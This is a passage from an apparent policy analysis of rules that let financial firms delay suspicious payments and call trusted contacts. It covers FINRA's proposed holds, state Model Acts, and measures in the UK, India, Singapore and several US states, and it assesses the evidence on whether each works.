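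The survey supports this only in part. Fewer than 7 per cent of firms replied, and firms that had struggled with a hold had more reason to reply. The survey also counted firms rather than holds, so the 53 per cent would include a large broker with one slow case among two hundred as well as a small one whose only case was slow. FINRA nevertheless infers from the same data that most matters are resolved within 55 business days, which doesn't follow from figures about firms. The survey does show that cases often run past the deadline, and that the delay is frequently on the government's side.

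To use the new extensions and hold a payment beyond 55 business days, a firm would have to ask the authority about the status of the case, receive no answer other than an automatic acknowledgement, and still reasonably believe that someone was exploiting the customer. A hold could therefore run from the 56th business day to the 145th because no official had told the firm anything about the case. This would protect the surveyor's $80,000 if she is being defrauded, but if she is not, she would wait almost seven months for her own money because an agency has a backlog. FINRA would require the firm to notify her and her trusted contact again at the first of these extensions, with the reason and the possible length, but she still could not release the money herself.

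FINRA acknowledges that long holds can cause customers to miss investment opportunities and that some customers will resent them as an intrusion on their autonomy, but it says it cannot gauge how large these drawbacks are. If a firm holds a trade and finds no exploitation, the cost depends mainly on how the price moved during the hold.

### A shorter delay for customers of any age

The speed bump in Notice 26-02, which would become Rule 2166, is meant to give the firm itself time to intervene. Staff would reach the customer away from the fraudster, explain the type of scam they suspect and try to persuade her not to go ahead. Adults without an impairment generally have no agency like APS to investigate on their behalf, so a long hold would serve no purpose. If the customer still wants to pay when the delay runs out, the rule would no longer protect the firm in holding the money, unless a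 regulator or a court has extended the delay.

In January FINRA proposed a limit of five business days. It had considered ten, which would leave more time to gather information and perhaps meet in person, but chose five out of concern for customers' autonomy and investment opportunities. The version it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that must approve its rules, has a limit of ten. Most of the other safeguards in the January draft follow Rule 2165, including notice within two business days.

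It is hard to say whether a ten-day hold would persuade more people than a five-day hold. FINRA cites the rigged-game experiment by Kircanski and colleagues as support for a cooling-off period, but no one in that experiment waited before deciding. The better argument for the longer limit is that an employee can easily need a week to notice the request, find a supervisor, reach a customer who isn't answering and get her into an office. In a romance-baiting case, meeting the customer probably matters more than the extra days.

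The draft also leaves a gap for AI persuasion because it defines fraud as a deceptive scheme by a third party that leads to a request "based on false or misleading information". The chatbot's appeal to the widower's guilt about his late wife may contain nothing false. A firm could argue that the appeal is undue influence and use Rule 2165 if he is 68, but neither rule would clearly cover a hold if he is 58 and in good health.

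### What commenters wanted, and where the proposals stand

FINRA's website shows 26 comments on the January notice, from brokers such as Fidelity and Robinhood, law-school clinics, state regulators and others. Firms and advocacy groups pushed for a longer speed bump, and FINRA agreed, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). In its *FINRA Regulatory Notice 26-02*, SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade group, supported letting trained specialists in fraud prevention or the protection of older investors place holds, since they often handle these cases already.

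The American Securities Association, another industry group, was warier. Its president, Chris Iacovella, wanted firms to be able to step in when they see warning signs, but without "months-long freezes" or intrusive data collection for investors who have done everything right. State regulators had raised a similar doubt in the previous round, in 2020, when FINRA wanted to allow holds longer than 25 business days. Their association, the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), preferred to keep that limit, which matched its own model law.

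Some other commenters wanted Rule 2165 to cover adults of all ages, but FINRA chose a separate, shorter rule for them. Others wanted it to cover older customers who are in cognitive decline but are not being exploited. FINRA said it had received too few comments to decide on that proposal.

FINRA filed its proposals with the SEC on 13 August 2026 as SR-FINRA-2026-018, which combines the ten-day speed bump with the 145-day maximum (FINRA, 2026). The SEC does not appear to have decided yet. FINRA still listed the filing as pending on 12 October, and by the start of December it had not announced an approval in its usual notices. The SEC generally has up to 240 days to decide after it publishes a proposal, so its deadline falls no earlier than mid-April 2027. Until the SEC approves the filing, the limit for specified adults remains 55 business days, and brokers who want to delay a younger customer's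 payment have to rely on their contracts or on state law.

### Whether these powers reduce exploitation

FINRA lists holds that stopped older investors from losing $60,000 to a romance scam, $50,000 to a brother-in-law, and $200,000 (about two-thirds of the investor's account) to a scam about a CIA lawsuit. But FINRA picked these cases to illustrate what holds can do, so they don't show how often a hold fails or stops a legitimate payment.

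Better evidence comes from state laws. In January 2016 NASAA's members approved a Model Act that states could copy. It let brokers and investment advisers delay a suspicious payment from an older customer's account and speak to a trusted contact, which privacy laws had made difficult. Like Rule 2165, it allowed these steps but did not require them. Firms already had to report suspicious payments to the US Treasury, but the money was often hard to recover by the time anyone investigated. Thirty states had adopted similar provisions, at different times, by the end of 2020.

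Carlin and colleagues used the differences in when states adopted the law as a natural experiment. Suppose one state adopted it in 2017 and another in 2019. In 2018, the second state shows roughly what would have happened in the first without the law. If reports of exploitation rose by 10 per cent in the second state and by 6 per cent in the first, the researchers would attribute the difference to the law. This is sound only if states did not time their laws to a change in exploitation that would have happened anyway. The researchers found that neither past cases nor the size of the elderly population predicted when a state would adopt, and they checked whether states were diverging before adoption. They also tested for a known bias that can arise when early adopters are the comparison group for later ones while the law is still changing reports of exploitation in the early states.

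They mainly measured the number of cases of elder financial abuse that financial firms reported to the Treasury each month in each county. In the August 2022 manuscript, from before the paper's publication in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, they estimate that the laws reduced this number by 3 per cent of a standard deviation by the first year and 7 per cent by the second. A standard deviation measures how much the counts typically vary, so if it were ten reports a month, the second-year drop would be 0.7 of a report a month, not 7 per cent of all reports. That is small, but the reports cover only suspected abuse that financial professionals came across.

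A drop in brokers' reports to the Treasury does not necessarily mean less abuse, because the law also helps brokers rule out false alarms. Before the law, a broker who was uneasy about a $30,000 withdrawal might have filed a report to be safe. Under the law, he can call the customer's daughter, learn that the money is for a new roof and file nothing. The researchers therefore also examined the financial crimes against older people that local police report to the FBI's national incident database, since brokers' filing decisions do not directly affect those figures. These crimes also fell significantly after states adopted the law, and those involving more money fell most.

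The police figures make it much less likely that better screening explains everything, but they don't rule out every explanation of this kind. If a broker alerts a customer's daughter and she discovers that her brother has been taking their mother's money, the family may settle it among themselves without going to the police, and the crime would be missing from the figures. The true effect could also be larger than the estimate. A firm that stops a theft of more than $5,000 generally still has to report the attempt, so the Treasury count includes some thefts that the law prevented.

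Other results are also consistent with a real effect. The drop in reports was larger in counties with more financial professionals per head and where older people were more isolated. The researchers measured isolation by Facebook connections and the number of religious congregations. The drop also grew over time, as expected if firms needed to train staff and collect the names of contacts. The researchers found no increase in regulatory action against advisers, and so no sign that professionals were abusing their new powers.

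Brokers appeared to achieve less than investment advisers. Advisers' stronger legal duty to put the client first might explain the difference. But from February 2018, Rule 2165 gave brokers in every state a similar power to place holds. After that date, comparing states with and without the law would understate the effect of brokers' holds, because brokers in both groups of states could place them.

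The study cannot separate the effect of the holds from that of the calls, because the Model Act gave states both powers on the same day. One of the few hints comes from the head of Alabama's securities division, who told the researchers that staff handled nine out of ten cases by reaching a trusted contact and stopped a payment only as a last resort. If that is typical, most of the benefit may come from a conversation with somebody the customer trusts, and longer holds would add little. But this is one official's estimate, and a call may be more persuasive when everyone knows that the firm can also stop the payment.

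It is also unclear whether the result would carry over to fraud by AI systems. Part of the effect may be deterrence, as relatives and carers learn that a firm is watching the account. They were behind a large share of the abuse in the period studied. In a sample of 1,051 Treasury reports that Carlin and colleagues cite, 36 per cent named a family member as a suspect and 25 per cent a carer, while 51 per cent involved strangers. A nephew who hears that his aunt's broker may ring her daughter has good reason to give up. A criminal running an AI agent from another country has no family standing to lose and can approach thousands of other people at almost no cost, so a hold will rarely deter him. To work against him, the hold has to stop the payment and change the customer's mind.

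## Delays and account restrictions that the law imposes

FINRA's Rule 2165 allows a broker to hold a payment but doesn't require it. Some governments have gone further and may delay every payment of a certain type, whether or not anyone suspects fraud. The United Kingdom lets banks delay a payment they suspect is fraudulent, and the customer can't refuse the delay. British banks must also refund most victims of authorised payment scams, which gives them a financial reason to delay payments that no law requires them to stop. Police in Singapore can restrict the bank accounts of a person who won't believe that someone is scamming her.

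The delays get longer, and harder for the customer to override, as the grounds become more specific to her:

| Measure | Trigger | Longest delay | Can the customer override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's proposed lag | A transfer of ₹10,000 or more to a personal or small-business account | 1 hour | Yes, by exempting the payment or the payee |
| UK delay power | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer | End of the fourth business day | No, though the bank must stop once it is satisfied |
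| Singapore restriction order | Police have reason to believe that she will pay a scammer | 180 days | Only by persuading the police |

### Delays on every payment of a type

Suppose a man in Pune gets a call from someone posing as a police officer, who tells him to send ₹80,000 at once or face arrest. Under a proposal in the Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), his bank would set the money aside but wait an hour before sending it, and he could cancel for any reason. If the payment looked unusual, the bank would also explain its suspicion and ask him to confirm. If he still wanted to pay, the bank would have to go ahead. Payments to merchants would be exempt, because card and payment networks usually have a way to reverse them.

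The central bank chose ₹10,000 (roughly $100) as the threshold because transfers above it make up about 45 per cent of reported frauds but 98.5 per cent of the money lost. That is a good reason to leave small payments alone, but these figures don't show how many honest payments the delay would affect. Honest payments surely make up the great majority of transfers above ₹10,000 too.

The Reserve Bank of India concedes that the proposal has a more serious weakness. Customers could exempt an urgent payment or a particular payee from the lag, and a fraudster could persuade the victim to do so. Someone who can persuade a victim to send ₹80,000 can probably persuade them to exempt the payee first. The same paper also proposes requiring customers aged 70 and over, and those with disabilities, to have a person of their choice approve transfers above ₹50,000. They could opt out or name a different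 person only after a 24-hour wait. A similar wait before a new exemption took effect would make it much less useful to a fraudster in a hurry. The proposals were not final and were open for public comment until 8 May 2026, according to Moneylife's *RBI's Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* (2026).

China's central bank imposed a much longer delay in December 2016. Banks had to wait 24 hours before completing most transfers that individuals made at cash machines to other people's accounts, and customers could cancel in the meantime. A day is long enough for panic to fade and for a relative to hear about the payment. But the rule covered only cash machines, so it would not have affected the woman with the fake security alert, who used her bank's app. In 2019 the central bank let banks drop the delay if the machine showed the payee's partly masked name and warned that the money would arrive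 immediately.

South Korea delays the recipient instead. When a transfer of 1 million won (roughly $700) or more arrives, the account holder cannot withdraw that money from a cash machine for 30 minutes. The victim has already paid by then, so the delay helps only if she quickly realises what has happened and alerts her bank in time for it to have the money frozen. An hour's delay in India would have much the same limit. It could save the man in Pune if he hung up and rang his brother, but probably not if the caller kept him on the line.

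A before-and-after comparison of India's figures could also easily mislead. The value of reported digital payment fraud tripled from ₹7,465 crore in 2023 to ₹22,848 crore in 2024 (a crore is 10 million). In 2025 it hardly changed, at ₹22,931 crore, although the number of reports rose from 2.4 million to 2.8 million. If India had introduced the lag in January 2025, the lag would have appeared to stop the growth in value. A convincing test would need a comparison group, which India could create, for instance, by starting the lag at some banks a few months before others.

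### The UK power to delay a suspicious payment

A British bank must ordinarily follow its customer's instructions, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023). Fraudsters had deceived Fiona Philipp into sending £700,000 of savings to accounts in the United Arab Emirates in 2018, and she argued that Barclays should not have made payments it had reason to think resulted from fraud. Earlier cases had required a bank to hold back when an agent, such as a company director, seemed to be stealing from the customer. The court held that this duty exists because a dishonest agent has no real authority to give the instruction. Mrs Philipp had given clear instructions herself, so Barclays had to carry them out promptly, however unwise they were. The court let her pursue a narrower claim that the bank had been too slow in trying to recover the money. It said that regulators,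 the government and Parliament should decide who bears such losses.

Payment law added a deadline to this duty. In most cases the money had to reach the payee's bank by the end of the next business day, according to the Treasury's explanatory memorandum (reproduced by Better Regulation). A bank that delayed a payment for three days to talk a customer out of a romance scam risked breaking the rules.

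HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) relaxed the deadline for banks to make payments, starting on 30 October 2024. Suppose a widow asks her bank on a Monday to send £12,000 to a man she has never met. The bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than her has acted fraudulently or dishonestly. If it does, it can delay the payment until the end of Friday, three business days beyond the usual deadline. People call this a 72-hour power. The bank may use the time only to contact her or another relevant party, such as the police or the man's bank, and decide whether to pay. By the end of Tuesday it must also tell her that it is delaying the payment, why, and anything she needs to do. If the delay costs her a late-payment charge or interest, the bank must cover it.

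Unlike Rule 2165, the UK power covers customers of any age, but it allows a delay of at most four business days instead of 55, and the bank pays for some of the harm a mistaken delay causes. It covers only sterling payments within the UK that the payer initiates, which excludes card payments to a shop. The wording "fraud or dishonesty" also seems to exclude a chatbot that appeals to a widower's guilt without telling him anything false.

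The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK financial firms, explains what it counts as reasonable grounds in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). The bank needs more than speculation but less than knowledge. An unusual payment alone justifies only further inquiry, because people do sometimes buy cars or lend money to their children. The bank must also release the money as soon as it is satisfied, rather than routinely waiting until the fourth day. The FCA interprets the compensation rule narrowly. If the widow's money was really for an investment and the price rose while she waited, the bank would not have to make up the difference.

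Some firms asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious when the delay ended but had learned nothing new. The FCA replied that a delay does not change the terms on which a bank may refuse a payment. Refusal may not be enough, because a customer who trusts the fraudster can send the money through another firm, as some respondents pointed out. The FCA therefore made clear that banks can also try other ways of dissuading the customer from paying.

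How often banks use the power is unclear. In an answer to Parliament in June 2026, the minister responsible said the Treasury collects no data on it (Blake, 2026, *Payments*). The FCA expects banks to record the reason for each delay, its length and whether they eventually made the payment. In 2024 it planned to collect such data from firms before designing a permanent monitoring scheme. Those records could show how many delayed payments banks later released, but not how many of those were legitimate, because some customers would have convinced the bank to pay and then lost their money.

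### Singapore's orders against one person's accounts

*Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (Chua, 2026) reports that victims in Singapore made the transfers themselves in about eight in ten scams in that period. The Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, is for the victims who go on paying after their family, their bank and the police have all told them that it is a scam.

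The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) describes how police in Singapore can restrict the bank accounts of someone being scammed. Suppose a retired teacher is about to send her savings to a man she met online, and her daughter goes to the police. An officer can issue a restriction order if he reasonably believes that the teacher will transfer money to a scammer, or withdraw cash or borrow for a scammer's benefit. The order must also be necessary to protect her, and the police must first have exhausted other ways of convincing her. By default, the order goes to the country's seven main retail banks, which then block transfers out of her accounts, cash machine withdrawals and all forms of credit.

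Blocking credit matters because victims often borrow after their savings have gone. Goh (2026) introduced further anti-scam powers to parliament in September 2026, in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*. Closing the debate, Goh described a 68-year-old man who had sent a fake employer about 128,000 Singapore dollars (S$), 80 per cent of his life savings. When officers reached him, he was about to send another S$64,000, which he had borrowed.

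The teacher can still get money for bills and daily expenses, but she has to apply to the police. Each order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, so she could face restrictions for 180 days. They can cancel it early if they think she is no longer at risk. She or a joint account holder can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal. No step requires a judge. The ministry says officers may use the extra time to gather evidence or enlist her family, so the order is meant to give them time to persuade her.

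*Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Shanmugam, 2026) reports that the police had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026. Nine were still in effect. The police had lifted one because they no longer thought the person was at risk, and two had expired after five extensions. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police had approved the requests. The banks said that a lighter restriction, such as a spending limit, would need significant changes to their systems, and the government decided not to make it a priority.

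Three completed orders are far too few to measure success, but two of them ended because they reached the legal time limit, not because the police thought the danger had passed. Six months without access to her savings may protect a victim from one fraudster, but she could resume paying him when the order ends. Nobody has reported what those two people did after regaining control of their accounts.

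The orders cannot explain much of the recent fall in Singapore's scam losses. Fadli Fawzi (2026) told parliament in *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* that losses fell from more than S$1.1 billion in 2024 to S$913.1 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they were about S$411 million, 17.9 per cent lower than a year earlier. Even if each of the 12 orders had saved S$1 million, the total would be only S$12 million, while losses fell by more than S$186 million in 2025 alone. Other anti-scam measures also began in 2025. The police set up a team to trace cryptocurrency in March. From October the authorities introduced caning for money mules, who let criminals use their accounts, and began to restrict mules' access to banking and phone lines.

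The law that parliament passed in September 2026 will let police have an account disabled for up to 30 days, with one extension of the same length, if they suspect that somebody will use it in a scam. Nobody has to convince the victim, and disabling the receiving account could also protect people whom the police have never identified. But innocent people may lose access to their accounts, a worry that members of parliament raised in the debate, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). People who lose access can apply for living expenses and appeal to the police. Goh wanted to design the appeals carefully because scammers already coach victims on what to tell bank staff, and would probably coach money mules too.

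### Refunds that give banks a reason to delay

A bank that loses nothing when a customer pays a fraudster has little reason to use a power to delay payments. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) changed this on 7 October 2024 by introducing a refund requirement. If a man sends £10,000 to a fake landlord, his bank must now normally refund him within five business days, minus an excess of up to £100 if it chooses to charge one. It can recover half of the refund from the bank that received the money. The requirement covers up to £85,000 per claim.

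A bank can refuse a claim if the customer was too careless, for example by disregarding a relevant warning. It cannot use this exception, or charge the excess, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The regulator defines vulnerability by personal circumstances instead of age, so grief or loneliness could count. Banks apply this definition very unevenly. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the consultancy Frontier Economics wrote for the regulator, found that banks identified the customer as vulnerable in anywhere from 2 to 38 per cent of claims.

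Frontier Economics compared payments from April to December 2023, before the final rules were published, with those in the year from October 2024. After allowing for seasonal peaks, it estimated that the value of authorised payment scams through Faster Payments, the UK's main instant payment system, was about 21 per cent (£73 million a year) lower in the later period. Scam losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116, and the share of losses that victims got back rose from 54 to 65 per cent. The PSR (2026) gives a higher share, 88 per cent over the 18 months to March 2026, because it excludes losses that the rules do not cover.

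The rules applied to every bank at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The evaluation instead examined which firms improved most. Before 2024, many large banks had signed a voluntary code. In 2023, signatories refunded 68 per cent of their customers' losses, compared with 17 per cent at other firms. The banks that received the fraudulent payments had generally paid nothing, whether or not they had signed. If the financial incentive worked, fraud should have fallen most at the firms that had the most to lose from the new rules.

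The five firms that received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52 and 94 per cent. Among the five that received the least, the largest cut was 23 per cent and some firms did not improve. One firm outside the code told the evaluators that the prospect of paying refunds was the main reason it invested in fraud controls, including a system to hold and release risky payments. But firms with unusually bad figures in 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway, and those with weak controls had more room to catch up. The pattern and the interviews make it likely that the refund duty reduced fraud, but not that it caused the whole 21 per cent fall.

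The separate power to delay payments began 23 days after the refund duty, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. They probably work best together, since the refund duty gives banks a reason to stop a payment and the delay power gives them time to do it.

The evaluation also provides the least evidence on frauds with some of the largest losses. To compare the two periods fairly, it counted the value only of scams that victims reported within six months, but victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. The banking industry's figures, which count claims when banks close them, showed an increase in 2025, partly because they include investment scams from before the rules. It is therefore too early to know whether the refund duty reduced romance-baiting.

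There is little sign so far that refunds lead customers to stop taking care or invent claims, as critics often worry they will. Banks rejected 0.5 per cent of claims by value because they had confirmed that the customer was the fraudster, though some firms suspect more false claims than they can prove. Only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025, so customers could become less careful if more of them learn that a refund is likely.

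The policy costs banks an extra £44 million to £56 million a year for prevention, claims handling and compliance, so the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Those costs don't include the time that honest customers lose when a bank questions or delays a payment. Banks reported that they apply their extra checks mostly to risky payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges or abroad, and to some customers they consider vulnerable.

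### When fraud moves to another channel

Counting fraud outside the rules makes the net benefit uncertain. The refund duty does not cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or, in most cases, payments between two accounts in the customer's own name. A fraudster can avoid it by having the victim send money abroad or buy cryptocurrency first.

Losses from scams that used international payments were fairly stable between 2020 and 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the refund duty caused the whole increase, and if scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, Frontier Economics estimates the policy's net effect at between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. The first assumption is harsh on the policy, because banks and fraudsters were also changing for other reasons. The evaluation also assumes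 that fraud would have stayed flat without the policy, although AI tools and growing online payments would probably have increased it.

Losses from scams through cryptocurrency exchanges rose by a larger amount over the same two years, from about £59 million to £153 million. The increase began in 2023, before the duty took effect, so much of it probably reflects the growth of cryptocurrency. Most banks also include these scams in their totals, so the 21 per cent fall already allows for much of the increase.

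Either British reform would do little for Fiona Philipp if she made the same payments today. Her £700,000 went abroad, so neither the refund duty nor the power to delay would apply. Singapore's restriction orders have a similar gap because they bind only banks. When a member of parliament asked about cryptocurrency exchanges, remittance companies and e-wallets, Sun (2025) accepted in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* that scammers could use them too.

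In the United States, fraudsters can use cryptocurrency kiosks to get round the banks, even when the victim knows nothing about cryptocurrency. A kiosk looks like a cash machine and often stands in a convenience store or petrol station. The fraudster tells the victim to withdraw cash, sends her a code to scan and stays on the phone while she feeds in the notes. The machine converts the cash into cryptocurrency and sends it to his digital wallet, usually within minutes. Her bank sees only a cash withdrawal, and it can no longer hold the money once she has left the branch. Nobody can reverse the cryptocurrency payment without the recipient's cooperation.

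Americans reported losing more than $110 million through these kiosks in 2023, nearly ten times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC. The FBI's separate count reached about $247 million in 2024, roughly a third more than the year before. Stricter checks on bank transfers may have pushed some fraud towards kiosks, but the number of kiosks also grew quickly after 2020, so the rise in losses can't be used to measure how much fraud moved.

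Several states responded by capping kiosk transactions, and some also required refunds. California has limited each customer to $1,000 a day since January 2024. A 2024 Minnesota law limited new customers to $2,000 a day and required operators to refund a new customer in full if fraudsters had induced the payment and the customer reported it within 14 days. In 2025, Arizona adopted a similar limit for new customers and allowed 30 days to claim a refund.

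A daily cap acts as a partial circuit breaker, because a victim who brings $15,000 to a machine can pay in only a small part of it that day. But a fraudster who has her trust can send her back each morning, or to another company's machine. Minnesota's law treated a customer as new for only 72 hours, so by the fourth day a victim had lost the lower limit and the right to a refund on further payments. National losses kept rising in 2024, but most states had no such law then, so the total is not evidence of whether the limits worked. A fair test would compare states that adopted limits at different times, as Carlin and colleagues did for the laws on holds. It would also count losses through gift cards, wire transfers and online exchanges, since fraudsters may have sent their victims there instead.

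## Trusted contacts in finance

The surveyor whose broker is holding her $80,000 may not believe what the broker tells her. She has exchanged messages with the man online for three months and may never have met the compliance officer who stopped the payment. She might listen to her sister. If she has named her sister as her trusted contact, the firm can call the sister, explain its suspicion and ask for help. OpenAI also uses the term "trusted contact" for a ChatGPT feature.

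The sister gains no power over the account, so she cannot place a trade, withdraw money or cancel the transfer. With a power of attorney, she could do whatever the document allowed, which might include sending the $80,000 herself. As a joint account holder, she could normally trade and withdraw money on her own. A guardian would make decisions in the surveyor's place. An emergency contact, in the everyday sense, is the person a hospital calls after an accident, and most people would not expect that person to hear about their investments.

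### What Rule 4512 requires

US brokers have had to ask customers for a trusted contact since February 2018. FINRA's *4512. Customer Account Information* requires firms to make reasonable efforts to obtain an adult's name and contact details for each account, whatever the customer's age, except for accounts held by institutions or by anyone with at least $50 million in assets. The duty is light, because FINRA accepts a single question on an account-opening form as a reasonable effort, and the firm can open the account even if the customer leaves the answer blank. For accounts that already existed in 2018, the firm can wait until it next updates the customer's records.

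The firm must also tell the customer in writing what it may use the contact for. It may ring the sister to discuss possible financial exploitation, check the surveyor's address or health, or find out whether the surveyor has a guardian, an executor, a trustee or someone with a power of attorney. It may also tell her about a hold. For these purposes it can disclose information about the account, so the broker could tell the sister how much money the surveyor wants to send and where. The rule limits the reasons for a call but doesn't list which details the firm may share.

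The surveyor gives this permission when she names her sister, probably at a time when nobody is pressing her for money. The firm doesn't need to ask again on the day of the transfer, when she might refuse. But she can name someone else at any time, and a fraudster could persuade her to do so. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11* (2017) treats a switch from a close relative to an unknown third party as a possible warning sign. Rule 4512 has no waiting period for such a change, whereas under a proposal in India, customers aged 70 and over would have to wait 24 hours to replace the person who approves their large payments.

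A firm may call the contact before it places a hold. After placing one, it must notify her under Rule 2165 unless it cannot reach her or reasonably believes that she is involved in the suspected exploitation. If it suspects her but needs time to investigate, it can wait, though FINRA expects it to notify her if it clears her. The contact cannot decide whether the hold stays. If the sister says that the platform is genuine, or the surveyor objects to the hold, the firm should weigh what they say against its other information.

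Firms don't have to tell people that a customer has named them as a trusted contact. A customer's sister may therefore first learn of her role when a stranger calls, says he works for a brokerage and wants to talk urgently about the customer's money. A careful person would suspect a scam and hang up.

### How many investors have named one

In surveys by FINRA's foundation, the share of US investors who said they had authorised a trusted contact rose from 38 per cent in 2021 to 42 per cent in 2024. In 2024, 53 per cent said they had not. Among those without a contact, 81 per cent did not recall a firm asking them to name one and 49 per cent said they would be willing to, according to FINRA. If everyone who was willing did so, about 68 per cent of investors would have a contact.

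Some of the 81 per cent will have been asked on a long form and forgotten. The host of a FINRA podcast, *Preventing Financial Exploitation* (2023), said she had closed her broker's request because she was in a hurry, and later couldn't work out how to add a contact. But some firms do fail to ask. According to FINRA's *Senior Investors and Trusted Contact Persons*, its examiners have found firms that asked only their older customers, or left the question out of the letter they send every three years to update customers' records.

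Other customers decline to name a contact. Jim Wrona, a FINRA lawyer, said on the podcast that some believe it would grant power of attorney, while others don't want relatives to know about their money or fear seeming to need help. He recommended asking "Whom would you like to designate?" instead of whether the customer would like to designate anyone. Some firms remind staff to ask whenever they open the records of a customer without a contact. FINRA presents these as practices that have worked for firms, but it gives no figures for how much each one helps.

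### The Ontario experiment

The Ontario Securities Commission's *Protecting Aging Investors through Behavioural Insights* (2020) tested whether the wording of a form affects investors' willingness to appoint a trusted contact. The commission and the consultancy BEworks recruited 908 English-speaking Canadian investors aged 55 and over, with an average age of 66, for an online experiment. Each participant saw one of four forms at random and then had to say whether they would like to appoint a contact. All four forms explained what a trusted contact does and when a firm would call one. The three redesigned forms added that Canadians lose billions of dollars a year to fraud, that older investors are more likely to be victims, and that 90 per cent of Canadians support the idea of naming a contact. Two of the redesigned forms also asked participants to recall a past financial decision, in the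 hope of making them more willing to accept.

| Form | Participants | Said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Control, based on forms already in use | 228 | 48.7% |
| Two statements, after recalling a poor financial decision | 222 | 49.1% |
| Two statements, after recalling a smart financial decision | 233 | 53.2% |
| Two statements only | 225 | 60.0% |

The commission reported that the best form increased the likelihood of appointing a contact by 23 per cent in relative terms, from 48.7 to 60.0 per cent. That difference of 11.3 percentage points would mean about one extra contact for every nine customers who saw the form. The commission's summary suggests that nearly one in five investors might appoint a contact because of the form, but this is roughly the extra share among those who said yes, not among all investors.

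The difference was statistically significant, but with groups this small the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 percentage points. The other two redesigned forms contained the same two statements, yet neither did significantly better than the control, which casts some doubt on the result. Across all three redesigned forms, 54 per cent of participants said yes, about 5 points more than in the control group, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The commission concluded that recalling a past decision had no effect, but if so, all three forms should have done about equally well. Either the recall exercise cancelled out the benefit of the statements, or the best form's result was partly due to chance.

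The commission also recommends requiring customers to answer yes or no, so that they cannot skip the question. This is sensible advice, but the experiment did not test it, because everyone, including the control group, had to answer yes or no. The results also do not show which of the two statements mattered. The claim that older investors are more likely to be victims is itself disputable, since younger adults were more likely to report losing money in the FTC's American data.

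Participants could say yes with a single click, without supplying a name or phone number. They also remained unsure what they were agreeing to. Those who saw the best form correctly answered an average of 4.13 out of six questions about the contact's role, compared with 3.86 in the control group. A broker could run a better test by giving customers different forms at random and counting how many name a contact the firm can reach.

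### A more familiar name

FINRA's filing, which is still before the SEC, would let firms call a trusted contact an "emergency contact." The new name would not change what the contact may do, and firms would have to state in their procedures and training that the two terms mean the same thing. Firms could also ask a customer to apply one choice to all her present and future accounts, provided they let her choose account by account. Some customers have named a contact for one account and overlooked the others, which leaves the firm with nobody to call about those.

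SIFMA expects more clients to name a contact because they will understand the new term more easily. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes, thought the term would make little difference if firms used it consistently. It was more concerned that contacts go out of date after a death or a divorce, and wanted firms to review them every year.

FINRA cites no test of the new name. The name would probably make the request seem more ordinary, and customers used to giving their dentist an emergency contact might fill in the box without hesitating. But some might name the person they would want called in a medical emergency, without realising that the firm could discuss suspicious payments with that person. The written disclosure should prevent this if customers read it. An experiment like Ontario's could measure how many customers agree to name a contact and how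 many understand the contact's role.

### Whether the call works

Calling a trusted contact can clear up a false alarm. The contact can also try to persuade a customer who has more trust in her than in the firm. Wrona considered such persuasion particularly important in romance scams, where the firm needs an ally. He also described a firm that suspected a customer had dementia and called his niece. She got him medical help, and he stopped making unsuitable trades.

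Stories like this show that a call can work, but not how often it does. The study by Carlin and colleagues can't be used to measure this either, because the state laws introduced calls and holds together. The Alabama regulator's remark that staff handle nine out of ten cases by reaching a trusted contact is hard to interpret. Carlin and colleagues report him as saying in one place that firms use holds "as a last resort", and in another "as a deterrent". If holds work as a deterrent, they account for some of the success attributed to the calls.

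Firms could hardly resolve nine in ten of all suspicious cases by calling a trusted contact, since only 38 per cent of investors said in 2021 that they had named one. Perhaps the official counted only cases in which the customer had a contact, or included calls to relatives whom the customer had never formally named. Some customers may also have lost money in cases he called "handled". An experienced official's estimate is reasonable evidence that calls are routine in Alabama and that holds are much rarer. It cannot show how many losses the calls prevented, because he did not say how often calls failed or compare these customers with similar ones whom nobody called about.

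PIABA is less positive. It agrees that a quick call can often stop a scam, but in its members' experience firms "all too often" obtain a contact and then fail to use it. It also found no public case of FINRA taking enforcement action against a firm for failing to seek or use contacts. PIABA's members mostly see the failures because they meet people who have already lost money, while a regulator may hear more about the cases that firms caught in time, and neither can say what share of calls succeed.

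A large broker could test whether trusted contacts reduce fraud losses by prompting a random half of its customers to name one and then comparing losses in the two halves. Suppose that 1 per cent of customers lose money to fraud each year, that the prompt raises the share with a contact by 11 points, and that having a contact halves the risk. The prompt would then reduce the share of customers defrauded each year only from 1 per cent to about 0.945 per cent. To have a good chance of detecting such a small change within a year, the broker would need about a million customers in the trial. It would need far fewer if it studied only suspicious payments and randomly chose whether to ring the contact immediately or a day later, with the money on hold in both groups. That would show whether an early call persuades more customers to cancel, without denying anyone the call.

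### When the contact is the exploiter

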